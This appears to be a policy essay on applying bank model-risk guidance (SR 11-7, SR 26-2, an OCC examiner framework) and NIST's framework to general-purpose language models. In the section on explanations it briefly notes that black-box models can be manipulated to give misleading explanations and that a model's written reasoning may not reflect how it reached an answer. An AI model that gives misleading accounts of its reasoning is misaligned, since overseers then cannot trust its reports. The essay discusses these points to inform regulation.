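# Applying sector-specific AI rules to general-purpose models

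## What sector rules assume and how general-purpose models differ

Governments wrote many of their first AI rules for single fields, such as bank lending, medical devices and hiring. Lawmakers and standards bodies have since copied parts of those rules into guidance and law for the whole economy, where they now apply to AI models that do many jobs. Some of the copied rules still work for these models and some do not, mostly because of what their drafters could assume about older systems.

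In credit card lending, for example, a bank can decide on applications with a scorecard, a formula that gives points for a few facts about the applicant, such as income, time in the current job, time at the current address, and whether the applicant rents or owns. The bank adds up the points and compares the total with a cut-off based on how much risk it is willing to take. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) describes this process. It is a chapter of the examiners' manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, and its text dates from March 2007. The widely used FICO scores, which credit bureaus compute from a person's borrowing record, rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the following 24 months, so after two years the bank knows how good the ranking was. The FDIC expects a bank to use each model only for its intended purpose,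 or to test it again before using it for a new one, and to track overrides, which are cases where staff decided against the score.

The same bank probably also pays for access to a large language model. Its staff draft letters with it, its programmers write code with it, and customers type questions to it in the bank's app. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), an industry survey, 75% of respondents had AI for software engineering at pilot stage or beyond and 74% for customer support, though those figures count every kind of AI. The Brazilian bank Itaú opened a conversational assistant to about 300,000 customers as a first phase and wants to reach all its customers by the end of 2026, according to *How Itaú is building generative AI for its entire customer base* (2026), published by the supplier, OpenAI. Itaú's legal department has another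 tool, with a repository of more than 90 million documents. None of these uses produces a score that somebody can compare with later events, such as whether a borrower defaulted within two years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which US bank supervisors issued in April 2026, excludes generative AI.

Bank guidance of this kind is a sector framework, a set of rules or guidance for one regulated field with its own supervisor and regulated firms. The language model is a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks and is built into many products. One criterion in the EU's AI Act is whether a model is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) traces this generality to the training method. Developers build a scorecard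 from past cases with known outcomes, in this case loans that people did or did not repay. A language model learns by predicting missing words in huge amounts of text, and it can use what it learns for tasks that nobody trained it to do.

The developer (called the "provider" in EU law) is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on its own customers, patients, applicants or staff. For scorecards, these are either the same bank, or a vendor and a bank that both know what the score is for. The developer of a language model usually doesn't know who the deployer is or what it uses the model for.

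### Three assumptions

Sector frameworks for AI make three assumptions, and the easiest to see is bounded use: somebody fixes the system's purpose before testing, so the tests can cover it. To test a credit scorecard, a bank can hold back some old applications whose outcomes it knows, run the scorecard on them and count the errors. Wang and colleagues note that a fixed task gives a tester an obvious target, a known range of inputs to cover, and results that another tester can reproduce. A regulator can then set a standard, ask for the results before the system goes live, and treat any other use as a fault. In 1997 the OCC, which supervises US national banks, warned banks about their use of scorecards. One complaint was that banks had applied scorecards to products, applicants and regions for which they weren't developed, without checking that they worked there (OCC, 1997). Examiners could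 make that complaint only because each scorecard had been developed for a particular purpose. Medical device law goes further and makes a product's legal treatment depend on the use its maker intends.

A general-purpose model has no specific intended purpose, so testers rely on benchmarks, sets of questions meant to measure broad abilities such as reasoning. Wang and colleagues call the link between benchmark scores and performance on a specific real job "often quite tenuous". A deployer's instructions and extra training also change how the model behaves, even on what looks like the same task. The regulator can still demand tests, but it cannot say when there has been enough testing or object that a use falls outside the intended purpose.

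This can be overstated. Some dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, come from the model's abilities wherever it is used. Wang and colleagues accept rules on models themselves if the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology, if rules on uses would not work, and if the benefits outweigh the harm. A deployer can also restore the boundary. If the bank lets the model answer only questions about lost cards, the system has a specific purpose again, and testers can cover most of what it does. The EU's AI Act makes use of this by putting separate duties on models and on the systems that contain them.

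The "known users" assumption is that a firm or regulator can identify in advance both the people who operate a system and the people it affects. For the scorecard, these are loan officers and card applicants. When this holds, a regulator can require training for the officers and notice for the applicants, compare approval rates between groups of applicants, and identify which firm to fine. In a public chat service, anyone may type anything, about themselves or somebody else, and the developer usually knows little about who is using it or what the deployer has built. The regulator then has no list of operators to train and no defined group whose results it could compare. Itaú knows who its customers are, but it cannot know what they will ask.

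Liability for harm from general-purpose models is hard to assign. The law mostly limits liability to harm that a person could have foreseen, and Wang and colleagues see a general aversion to blaming the makers of general-purpose tools for distant downstream harm, much as courts do not blame telephone makers for crimes that people plan by phone. But since a few firms control the models on which everyone else builds, they do not conclude that developers should be free of liability. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a game-theoretic analysis of a model's developer and a specialist who adapts it, raises the concern that placing safety duties on the developer alone gives a "free pass" to specialists with risky or harmful uses.

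The last assumption is that each decision is separate and recorded, so that an outsider can check its reasons and outcome afterwards. An examiner who questions the refusal of a card application can pull the file, add up the points again and see whether an officer overrode the score. Later the examiner can compare accepted applicants' scores with their repayments. Most of what a bank does with a language model leaves no such file. If an officer refuses a loan after reading a model's summary of the customer's correspondence, the record shows the officer's decision but not how the summary affected it.

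Even a clean record may not help for long, because the model behind it changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked language models from five companies whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, while varying only the founder's gender, origin and university. The test ran three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls, and founders from elite universities got more money in every run. But a year after the September 2025 round, the companies had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth, still available under the same name, showed the bias at about four fifths of its earlier size, so a regulator relying on the 2025 figures would have been right about the direction of the bias but wrong about its size. The companies gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes. The study covers only one simulated task,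 and the problem doesn't arise when a deployer runs a downloadable model on its own machines, because nobody else can change it.

### How a sector rule spreads

A transplant is the adoption of a sector framework, or a main part of it, outside its own field. Transplants happen by four routes, which differ considerably in force.

A general framework may cite a sector rule. People who write guidance for the whole economy look for examples of good practice, and bank supervisors have documented it for decades. Citing a rule is easy and creates no obligations, but the general framework then includes the rule's ideas without the examiners who enforced them at banks.

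A legislature may copy the structure, which gives it legal force but often a different enforcer, and sometimes the copy fits badly. Wang and colleagues cite New Mexico's House Bill 60, which covers AI that generates content yet requires disclosure of who owns the datasets and of the "factors in the data" behind an output. That makes sense for a scorecard with a short list of variables, but it is hard to see what a developer would write down for a language model. Wang and colleagues find the reverse in a New York bill, which defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions but contains provisions on the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that are clearly meant for generative systems.

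Firms may pass a sector's rules on to their suppliers by contract. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank that buys a model should still understand its design, development data and performance, even though the vendor may keep the code secret. The bank would naturally ask for this information in the contract, so a software company with no bank supervisor can end up following bank practice. A bank may not have the bargaining power to get the same information from a large AI developer.

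Finally, reformers may propose a rule by analogy, as when they call for something like drug approval for AI models. At that point they have borrowed only an idea, though it may later reach a legislature.

In *Comparative Law as the Study of Transplants and Receptions*, a survey of legal borrowing between countries, Graziadei (2006) notes that countries may borrow a rule because they are reassured that somebody else has already tried it, and because they believe imitation is cheaper than invention, at least in the short term. Graziadei adds that borrowers have seldom examined closely what they took, and that borrowing can be an open admission that they lack the expertise to write their own rules.

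### Lessons from borrowing between countries

The word "transplant" comes from comparative law, which compares different legal systems. Scholars in that field debated transplants between countries rather than industries, so their argument applies here only by analogy, though the analogy is useful.

The legal historian Alan Watson argued in *Legal Transplants* (1993, first published in 1974) that a society's laws usually develop by borrowing rather than growing out of that society. He thought moving rules was "socially easy". In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) explains this partly by the fact that lawyers have to argue from precedent and authority, so they would rather take over an existing rule than make one up.

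Pierre Legrand denied that rules can move between legal systems as rules, because a rule's meaning comes from the legal culture of the people who read it. At best, "a meaningless form of words" crosses the border. The abstract of *A Impossibilidade de “Transplantes Jurídicos”*, a Portuguese version of Legrand's article against the metaphor of legal transplants, accepts that words and ideas migrate but says they never arrive unchanged. Graziadei thinks the claim that rules cannot move goes too far, since cultures are not so isolated from one another and some countries manage to enact the same law in several languages. Still, the history of the French civil code partly supports Legrand. French lawyers turned one article, on damage by things in a person's keeping, into a broad system of liability without fault, while Italy and the Netherlands, which had versions of the same code, never did.

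Teubner also disliked the metaphor because it suggests an organ that the body either accepts or rejects. His test case was "good faith", a principle of continental contract law that a 1993 EU directive on unfair consumer contracts brought into British law. British judges had earlier dismissed the principle as "unworkable in practice". Teubner expected it to act as a "legal irritant" rather than be accepted or rejected. It would unsettle the rules around it, lawyers would have to work out afresh what it meant in Britain, and both the principle and those rules would change.

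A rule extended from banking to the whole economy usually keeps the same courts and the same language, so Legrand's objection has less force. The supervisor changes, as do firms' record-keeping habits and, with general-purpose models, the thing being regulated. Teubner's picture seems the most useful of the three for understanding these changes. In banking, "validation" means an objective check that a model does its job and that its limits are known. The word may stay in the rule while what people do under that name changes completely.

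### For and against borrowing

The case for borrowing sector frameworks is mostly practical, since they have been in use for years and trained staff know how to apply them. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI companies have developed their risk practices in isolation, giving new names such as "red-teaming" to what other industries call risk assessment. It suggests following finance, where one person is in charge of each type of risk and these people meet regularly as a committee. An AI company could do the same for malware, discrimination and national security.

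The commentary also lists four ways in which AI risk is unusual: it changes fast, it often involves an adversary, it is very broad, and much of it falls on society rather than the firm. No single industry shares all four traits, so the commentary borrows from a different industry for each, with finance for speed and cybersecurity for adversaries. It advises against copying nuclear power because nuclear technology changes slowly. This is a sensible way to borrow, but rather little carries over. Risk committees can be copied because they work much the same whatever a firm makes, but legal rules about what a test must show depend on what is being tested.

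Wang and colleagues make most of the arguments against regulating general-purpose models themselves. Such rules have to leave out the details of any particular use, and most of the harm comes from those details. Regulators then fall back on what they can measure, such as the computing power used in training, and write broad, shallow rules. A badly fitting rule may also give false comfort if a firm files the paperwork and everyone assumes that somebody has checked.

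But their own preference is for rules on uses, and that is in effect an argument for keeping sector frameworks where they are. A bank that let a language model decide card applications would still be a lender making credit decisions, and lending law would still apply to it. The trouble starts when a rule leaves its field, or when the model's part in a decision is too diffuse for an examiner to find. How bad the trouble is varies from rule to rule, and four questions help to judge any one of them:

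1. What did its drafters take for granted about the system, its users and its decisions?
2. By which route did it spread, and who enforces it at the other end?
3. What failed when it met general-purpose models, and what held?
4. What repair have regulators tried?

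## Bank model risk guidance and the exclusion of generative AI

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk management, the practice of listing, testing, challenging and monitoring the quantitative models that a bank relies on. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. People outside banking also borrowed from it, including the US standards agency NIST in the playbook for its general AI framework. In April 2026 bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser and does not cover generative AI.

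### How the 2011 guidance worked

SR 11-7 defined a model as a method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to data to produce a quantitative estimate. The inputs could be words or an expert's opinion as long as the output was a number. Credit scorecards and formulas for valuing bond portfolios both qualified. Model risk was the chance of harm from a model that was wrong, or from a sound model used for the wrong purpose.

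Each bank kept an inventory of its models, including those in development and those it had recently retired. An entry gave the model's purpose, who was responsible for it and when it was last validated. Examiners could start by picking a few models from the list and asking for the files. The inventory worked because models were fairly easy to recognise and each had a definite job.

Validation had three parts:

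- Conceptual soundness is about the design. A reviewer reads how the developers built the model and asks whether their choices make sense, for instance whether the past borrowers in the data resemble the people who now apply.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened.
- Ongoing monitoring continues after launch. The bank checks that the software still runs as its developers intended, that customers and markets have not changed too much, and that staff are not overriding the model unusually often.

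The principle behind all of this was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. Under SR 11-7, this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus rises with loan volume has the wrong incentives, and one who cannot follow the mathematics lacks competence. Influence is probably the hardest to secure, because the head of lending may ignore the reviewer's report. The principle does not depend on how a model works, so it is the part of the guidance most likely to still apply when the technology changes.

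Models from outside vendors had to meet the same standards. A bank was supposed to get evidence from the vendor about the design and intended use, test the product on its own customers, and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew it. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on benchmarking against another model.

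SR 11-7 was formally only guidance. But examiners expected large banks to follow it, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered it a rule, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker.

### A scorecard and an assistant

Suppose, as an invented example of outcomes analysis, that a bank has made 10,000 loans and its scorecard predicts that 4% of the borrowers, or 400, will default. If borrowers default independently of one another, the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 20. Two years later the bank counts 470 defaults, about three and a half standard deviations above the prediction. Chance alone would produce an excess that large about once in 4,000 tries.

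That is a clear warning, although it doesn't tell the bank what went wrong. A recession hits many borrowers at once, so their defaults are not really independent. The validators would next check whether defaults rose about equally at every score, which would point to the economy, or whether the scorecard had stopped separating good borrowers from bad ones. Either way, the bank learned from its own records that the forecast was off, and an examiner could repeat the calculation in a few minutes.

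Suppose the bank puts a language-model assistant in its app to answer questions about cards and accounts. The assistant makes no forecast, so no later event can prove it wrong, but the bank can still test it. Staff write 300 questions, grade the answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct answers would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If customers ask 100,000 questions a month, that still allows up to 1,000 wrong answers. To lower the limit to 0.1%, staff would need to grade about 3,000 answers without finding an error.

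The bigger weakness is that the limit holds only for the kinds of question in the sample. Suppose a fifth of customers' questions are of kinds the staff did not think of, such as questions from someone who is being defrauded. The test contains no information about that fifth. In the worst case all those answers are wrong, and the limit on the overall error rate rises from 1% to about 21%. The real error rate is surely much lower, but the test cannot rule out 21%. Adding more questions of the same kinds would not help.

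A smaller problem is that two graders may disagree about whether an answer on overdraft fees was misleading, whereas a default is a matter of fact. Another is that the 300 clean answers came from the version of the model that the staff tested, which the developer may soon replace. Complaints give the bank some evidence, but customers complain only about errors they notice.

These difficulties come from open-ended uses of a language model. If the bank uses the same model to copy income figures from payslips into a form, staff can check each figure against the payslip. Outcomes analysis then works better than it does for the scorecard, because nobody has to wait two years for the outcome.

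### Explanations as a substitute

When outcomes are missing, a validator might hope to rely on conceptual soundness instead and judge the model by how it reaches its answers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) examines whether that is realistic. It was written for the Financial Stability Institute, the arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works with financial supervisors, and reviews the model risk guidelines of Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US.

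Few of these guidelines mention explainability, the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a person, but many of their provisions depend on it. Boards and senior managers should understand models well enough to challenge them. Documentation should set out a model's theory, assumptions and logic, and validators should judge whether the concept is sound. Under SR 11-7, business staff were also supposed to be able to question a model's assumptions when its output did not seem to make sense. The many parameters of a deep neural network interact in non-linear ways, so nobody can trace an output back to reasons of this kind. Language models also draw each word at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. Their developers disclose little about the training data.

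Guidelines also specify what a bank must do when a model changes, but it is unclear what counts as a change in a model that updates automatically. They call for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and more complex models get higher risk ratings. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark, the rules therefore require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

Banks can try to explain a complex model's predictions after the fact. One common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. An insurer using it might tell a driver that 40% of the change in the premium came from driving history. Another method, LIME, changes the inputs slightly, reruns the model and fits a simple formula to the results near that one case. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as a higher income for a refused borrower.

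All of these explanations come from a second calculation about the model, which can itself be wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that an explanation may not match what the model did, that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that one that holds for the cases studied may fail for a wider population. They add that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct. Researchers have also shown that people can manipulate a black-box model so that its explanations mislead. Language models can write out their own reasoning, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An odd explanation is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but because the validator has nothing to check an explanation against, a sensible one is weak evidence that the model is sound.

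Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not conclude that banks should avoid complex models. Their proposals are:

- Banks would set a standard of explainability for each use, stricter where a customer or regulator needs reasons or where errors cost a lot, and would use several explanation methods together.
- Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, for example by showing how much better it performs in varied conditions.
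- Supervisors could allow a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if it clearly performs much better than simpler ones. In return the bank would test its stability often, monitor outputs, add human oversight and install "circuit breakers" that stop it automatically in extreme conditions.
- For calculating the capital that a bank must hold, complex models might be limited to certain kinds of risk, or face a tighter floor under the resulting figure.

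A bank can reasonably give up explainability for better performance in a machine-learning model that scores loans, because it can measure how much better the model predicts. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge an argument by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always predict better. The bank cannot justify the same trade for the assistant in the app, because it cannot measure superior performance at an open-ended job. The safeguards carry over better, since a person can review the assistant's answers and a circuit breaker can shut it down even if nobody understands how it works.

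### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2, which the FDIC also joined, keeps most of the old vocabulary, including the inventory, effective challenge and all three parts of validation. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the change as a shift to a more flexible, principles-based approach. The new guidance differs from the old mainly in scope and force.

- A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method. Simple spreadsheet arithmetic falls outside, and so does software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.
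- The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- A bank may decide that a model is immaterial, judging by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. It may then do little more than identify the model and watch for changes.
- The agencies removed the expectation of an annual review, the term "model owner" and explicit duties for boards, along with much of the detail on development and validation, according to the consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.
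- Failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act on broken laws, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The guidance also loosens some expectations. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies now describe keeping a model inventory as "common industry practice" that supports good management. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits in the meantime. For conceptual soundness, the agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than studying the theory. This is a concession to machine learning, which remains in scope.

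In footnote 3, the agencies exclude generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as producing text) from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the right controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover, so in effect banks must govern these systems without advice from supervisors for now.

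The footnote may have changed nothing for the assistant in the app. A model must produce quantitative estimates to meet the definition, and the assistant produces text, so it was probably already excluded. The footnote matters more when a language model produces a number. If the bank has the model read a loan applicant's correspondence and return a probability of default, the result is a quantitative estimate that can be compared with repayments two years later, and all three parts of validation apply to it quite well. Yet the language model is out of scope because it is generative AI, while the neural network that did the same job last year is in scope. A rule based on how the model is used would have treated the two the same way.

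In principle, excluding generative AI from the guidance gives a bank a reason to switch to it from scorecards. The incentive is probably small, because the guidance has little force even for scorecards and lending law covers both.

The agencies presented the exclusion as temporary. In its bulletin on the change, the OCC (2026) said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. No such request seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

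### The OCC's examiner framework

On 4 November 2026 the OCC, acting alone, published the first federal document to partly fill the gap left by the exclusion of generative AI. The document, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is a framework for the agency's examiners. It uses the US government's official name for all AI since September 2026, shortened to SI. A footnote explains that the model risk guidance covers other kinds of model, so the framework is "more applicable to generative and agentic SI". Another footnote discloses that the OCC prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed and approved it.

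The framework has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Several have clear ancestors in model risk management.

| Model risk guidance | Examiner framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the model's purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Adds who or what may invoke the system, which data it may reach and what it may do |
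| Inventory of models | Inventory tied to use cases and their owners | Also covers how independently each system acts |
| Materiality, from exposure and purpose | Risk classification and criticality | Weighs how much agency the bank hands over, and whether errors can be undone |
| Validation | Testing; model risk management extensions | The bank may adapt scope, frequency and independence to models that vary or keep changing |
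| Ongoing monitoring | Performance monitoring | Covers rare harmful events as well as averages |
| Effective challenge | Internal audit and independent challenge; human review | Adds people who approve outputs or can interrupt the system |
| Vendor models | Third-party and vendor risk | Allows for vendors that update models continuously |

Other components cover privacy, cybersecurity, compliance, data governance and the bank's ability to keep running when a system fails. These matter more for software that takes actions than for software that only calculates. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes, for instance, that banks may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit.

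Testing and monitoring take the place of a separate outcomes analysis component, and the bank decides how much of each a use needs. Given the arithmetic of the 300 questions, this fairly reflects what anybody can do. It also means that "validation" now covers checks of very different strength, from comparing a count of defaults with the forecast to having someone judge whether a sample of answers is acceptable.

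The most useful change is in how the OCC ranks risk. Under SR 26-2, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity, and fixed-rule software usually isn't a model. In the examiner framework, the OCC considers consequences, how much agency the bank transfers, and how closely people watch. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. This approach makes sense for a general-purpose model, because one model may have dozens of uses and its complexity is the same in all of them.

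### Does a defined purpose restore bounded use?

The framework starts with purpose. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document, before launch and again after a material change, what a system is designed to do and not to do, who or what can invoke it, what data and systems it can reach, which actions it can take, and when a person must step in. At first glance, this seems to bring back bounded use.

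How much control a permitted use restores depends on what it restricts. Suppose the bank has an agent settle disputed card charges. The agent can read the customer's transactions and refund up to $50 per dispute, and it must pass anything larger to a member of staff. If it handles 2,000 disputes a month, it cannot wrongly refund more than $100,000 a month, even if it gets every case wrong. The bank knows this without estimating the error rate, provided that the payment software enforces the limit and the agent cannot get around it. A permitted use can therefore be a strong control for agents, and in one respect stronger than anything in SR 11-7, because it limits the damage from errors that nobody foresaw.

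But the limit applies only to refunds, so it doesn't protect a customer whose valid dispute the agent refuses or who gets bad advice about whether to report a fraud. To catch those errors, the bank still has to sample conversations, and customers still bring up things that staff didn't think to test. Many of the most common uses also have a purpose too broad to test. "Helping staff write and summarise documents" is an accurate description, but it covers both a birthday message and a summary of the correspondence in a loan file.

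A stated purpose fully restores bounded use for narrow tasks such as reading payslips, and partly restores it for agents with limited permissions. For open-ended assistants, it mostly lets an examiner say that a particular use went outside the approved one. That has some value, since the OCC made the same complaint about scorecards in 1997. But examiners would still have to find the unapproved use first, and according to the framework, the complexity and opacity of these systems may make it harder to prevent use outside approved boundaries.

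The other two assumptions, known users and auditable decisions, hold only in part. A bank can list the staff who may use an internal tool, so it knows who that tool's users are. In customer channels, users are becoming harder to know, because the framework's section on resilience allows for outside AI agents that deal with the bank on someone's behalf. A log can show every step that the dispute agent took, but it will not reliably show why the agent accepted one customer's claim and not another's.

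The framework is optional for banks. The OCC wrote it for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. Compliance officers still have good reason to read the framework, since it shows what examiners may ask. The OCC can revise those questions without new rules, and it has promised to update the framework regularly.

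State bank supervisors moved earlier, when their umbrella group published its own AI playbook in September 2026. It contains questions, documents to request and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Most of those are small and would fall below SR 26-2's $30 billion threshold, so the playbook may matter more to them than the federal guidance.

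### Models that the bank cannot inspect

Nearly every bank gets its language models from other companies. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that financial firms generally have neither the money nor the computing power to build their own. They also cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

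Supervisors differ on how banks should treat third-party models they cannot fully understand. The Japanese guidelines let a bank validate on the best information available, which would let through almost any model if the vendor discloses little enough. In the Emirates, a firm that does not fully understand a third-party model must not consider it fit for purpose. Read literally, that rule would bar every commercial language model, since even the developers cannot fully explain their models.

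SR 26-2 falls between them for the models it covers. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that, under a separate section on vendors, the principles "remain applicable" even where a bank cannot validate a product or get the information it asked for. If the vendor adapted the model for the bank, the bank should evaluate those adaptations as part of its validation. This would be sensible advice for a language model, because even though the bank did not train the model, it can test the instructions it wrote, the documents it chose for the assistant to consult and the permissions it set. But footnote 3 excludes generative AI, so the advice does not apply where vendors are most opaque.

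General rules on suppliers still apply. In September 2026 the federal agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk with less prescriptive guidance, and comments closed on 16 November. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) stresses that a bank would remain liable for its suppliers' actions when they carry out regulated banking activities. This liability gives the bank a strong reason to question its suppliers, even if it lacks the bargaining power to get answers.

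### Countries that kept generative AI in scope

The exclusion was a choice, since some other supervisors had the same materials to work with and drew the line elsewhere.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its model risk principles in May 2023. They closely resemble SR 11-7, but they define a model's output as qualitative as well as quantitative, so a system that answers in sentences can be a model. The PRA also lists lack of explainability among the factors that make a model complex and therefore subject to closer attention. The principles are aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital.

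Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises both banks and insurers. In its November 2023 draft of Guideline E-23, OSFI already expected validators to make sure that the people with a stake in a model can understand it. The final version, issued in September 2025, takes effect in May 2027. It names AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model and refers to "results" where the American text refers to quantitative estimates.

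The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) went further towards treating generative AI separately. Its 2024 review of banks' practice observed that generative AI is more general-purpose than the AI banks were used to, and that correct answers to test it against can be hard to find. It also found no established methods for explaining generative AI's outputs or assessing their fairness. In November 2025 MAS proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions, explicitly covering generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, institutions would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess the importance of each.

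A wider definition doesn't produce better evidence. A validator reviewing the app assistant in London has the same 300 questions and the same blind spot as one in New York. The London bank gets a more modest benefit from being in scope. The assistant goes on the list, somebody is responsible for it, and someone who didn't build it has to review it and can object. The American guidance calls for none of this for generative AI, although a well-run American bank may do it all anyway.

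### Caution or a gap

The agencies' decision can reasonably be defended. Much of SR 11-7 assumed that models produce numbers that could turn out wrong, so a bank that applied it to a chatbot would produce a lot of documentation and learn little. American Banker grants that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit. Guidance on a technology that changes every few months would also go out of date quickly, and banks might keep following it after it had stopped making sense. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the exclusion as a sign that progress is too fast for definitive guidance, but insists that banks still have to deal with the risks.

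Bank examiners still asked about AI. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the OCC and the Federal Reserve raised it in every routine examination, focusing on lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. The examiners were mostly gathering facts and had not required specific practices. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, argued in September that examiners already had tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

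The case against the exclusion is that the agencies removed the old framework before they had a replacement. American Banker considers that risky. It cites a count by Gallagher Re and MIT in which US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but this is weak evidence because there were hardly any such products to sue over in 2021 and the figure is not specific to banks. The timing is stronger evidence, since six and a half months passed between SR 26-2 and the OCC's framework while banks kept launching assistants and agents. In the same month that the guidance left out multi-purpose systems, *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) described banks racing to understand their risks.

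*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress to take the opposite approach to agentic AI from the federal agencies. By October, bank regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

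The two readings disagree less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the old guidance. Outcomes analysis does fail for open-ended uses, and conceptual soundness is hard to establish for any large neural network. The agencies were right not to claim otherwise. But the inventory and effective challenge never depended on numerical forecasts. A bank can list every place where it uses a language model, and it can give a competent person outside the project the authority to stop a launch. The agencies could have kept those two elements for generative AI in a couple of sentences and left the rest for the request for information. Instead, the footnote excluded generative AI from all of the guidance, and the OCC's framework has since brought most of it back as questions that an examiner may or may not ask.

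## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework as general guidance

In a 2020 law, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on AI risk for the whole economy, and NIST published the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023. In February 2026, financial firms and their industry bodies published a version for their own sector, with the US Treasury's backing. A few of the ideas in the general framework's supporting material came from bank supervision, so the financial version applies them to banks again.

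### The four functions

NIST divides the work into four functions, with 19 categories and 72 subcategories beneath them.

- **Govern** applies to the whole organisation. Managers decide how much risk they will accept and who answers for each system. They also train staff, keep an inventory and plan how to retire old systems.
- **Map** applies to one system. Staff write down what it is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. They then make a first decision on whether to go ahead at all.
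- **Measure** is testing, before launch and regularly afterwards. Staff check accuracy, safety, security, privacy and bias, and they record any risk that they cannot measure.
- **Manage** is deciding what to do about the results. For each serious risk, managers choose to reduce it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. They also need a way to switch the system off.

NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and then Map, and to repeat the cycle as systems change. Organisations may use only the parts that suit them. A separate online Playbook contains suggested actions and reading for each subcategory.

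### How much came from banks

The framework cites no bank guidance. NIST adapted its definition of risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a White House circular, and its definition of an AI system from ISO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The format, a core set of functions with outcomes under each, resembles NIST's earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy. NIST also took its definition of validation from an ISO quality standard, which describes it as objective evidence that something meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application". Bounded use would therefore be in the framework even without SR 11-7.

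The Playbook shows the influence of bank guidance. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page on that function, describes inventories as "a common element of traditional model risk management approaches" and cites page 26 of the OCC's handbook. It also recommends "effective challenge". In SR 11-7, that principle included reviewers' incentives, but the Playbook page addresses them under a different heading, where it suggests preventing conflicts of interest.

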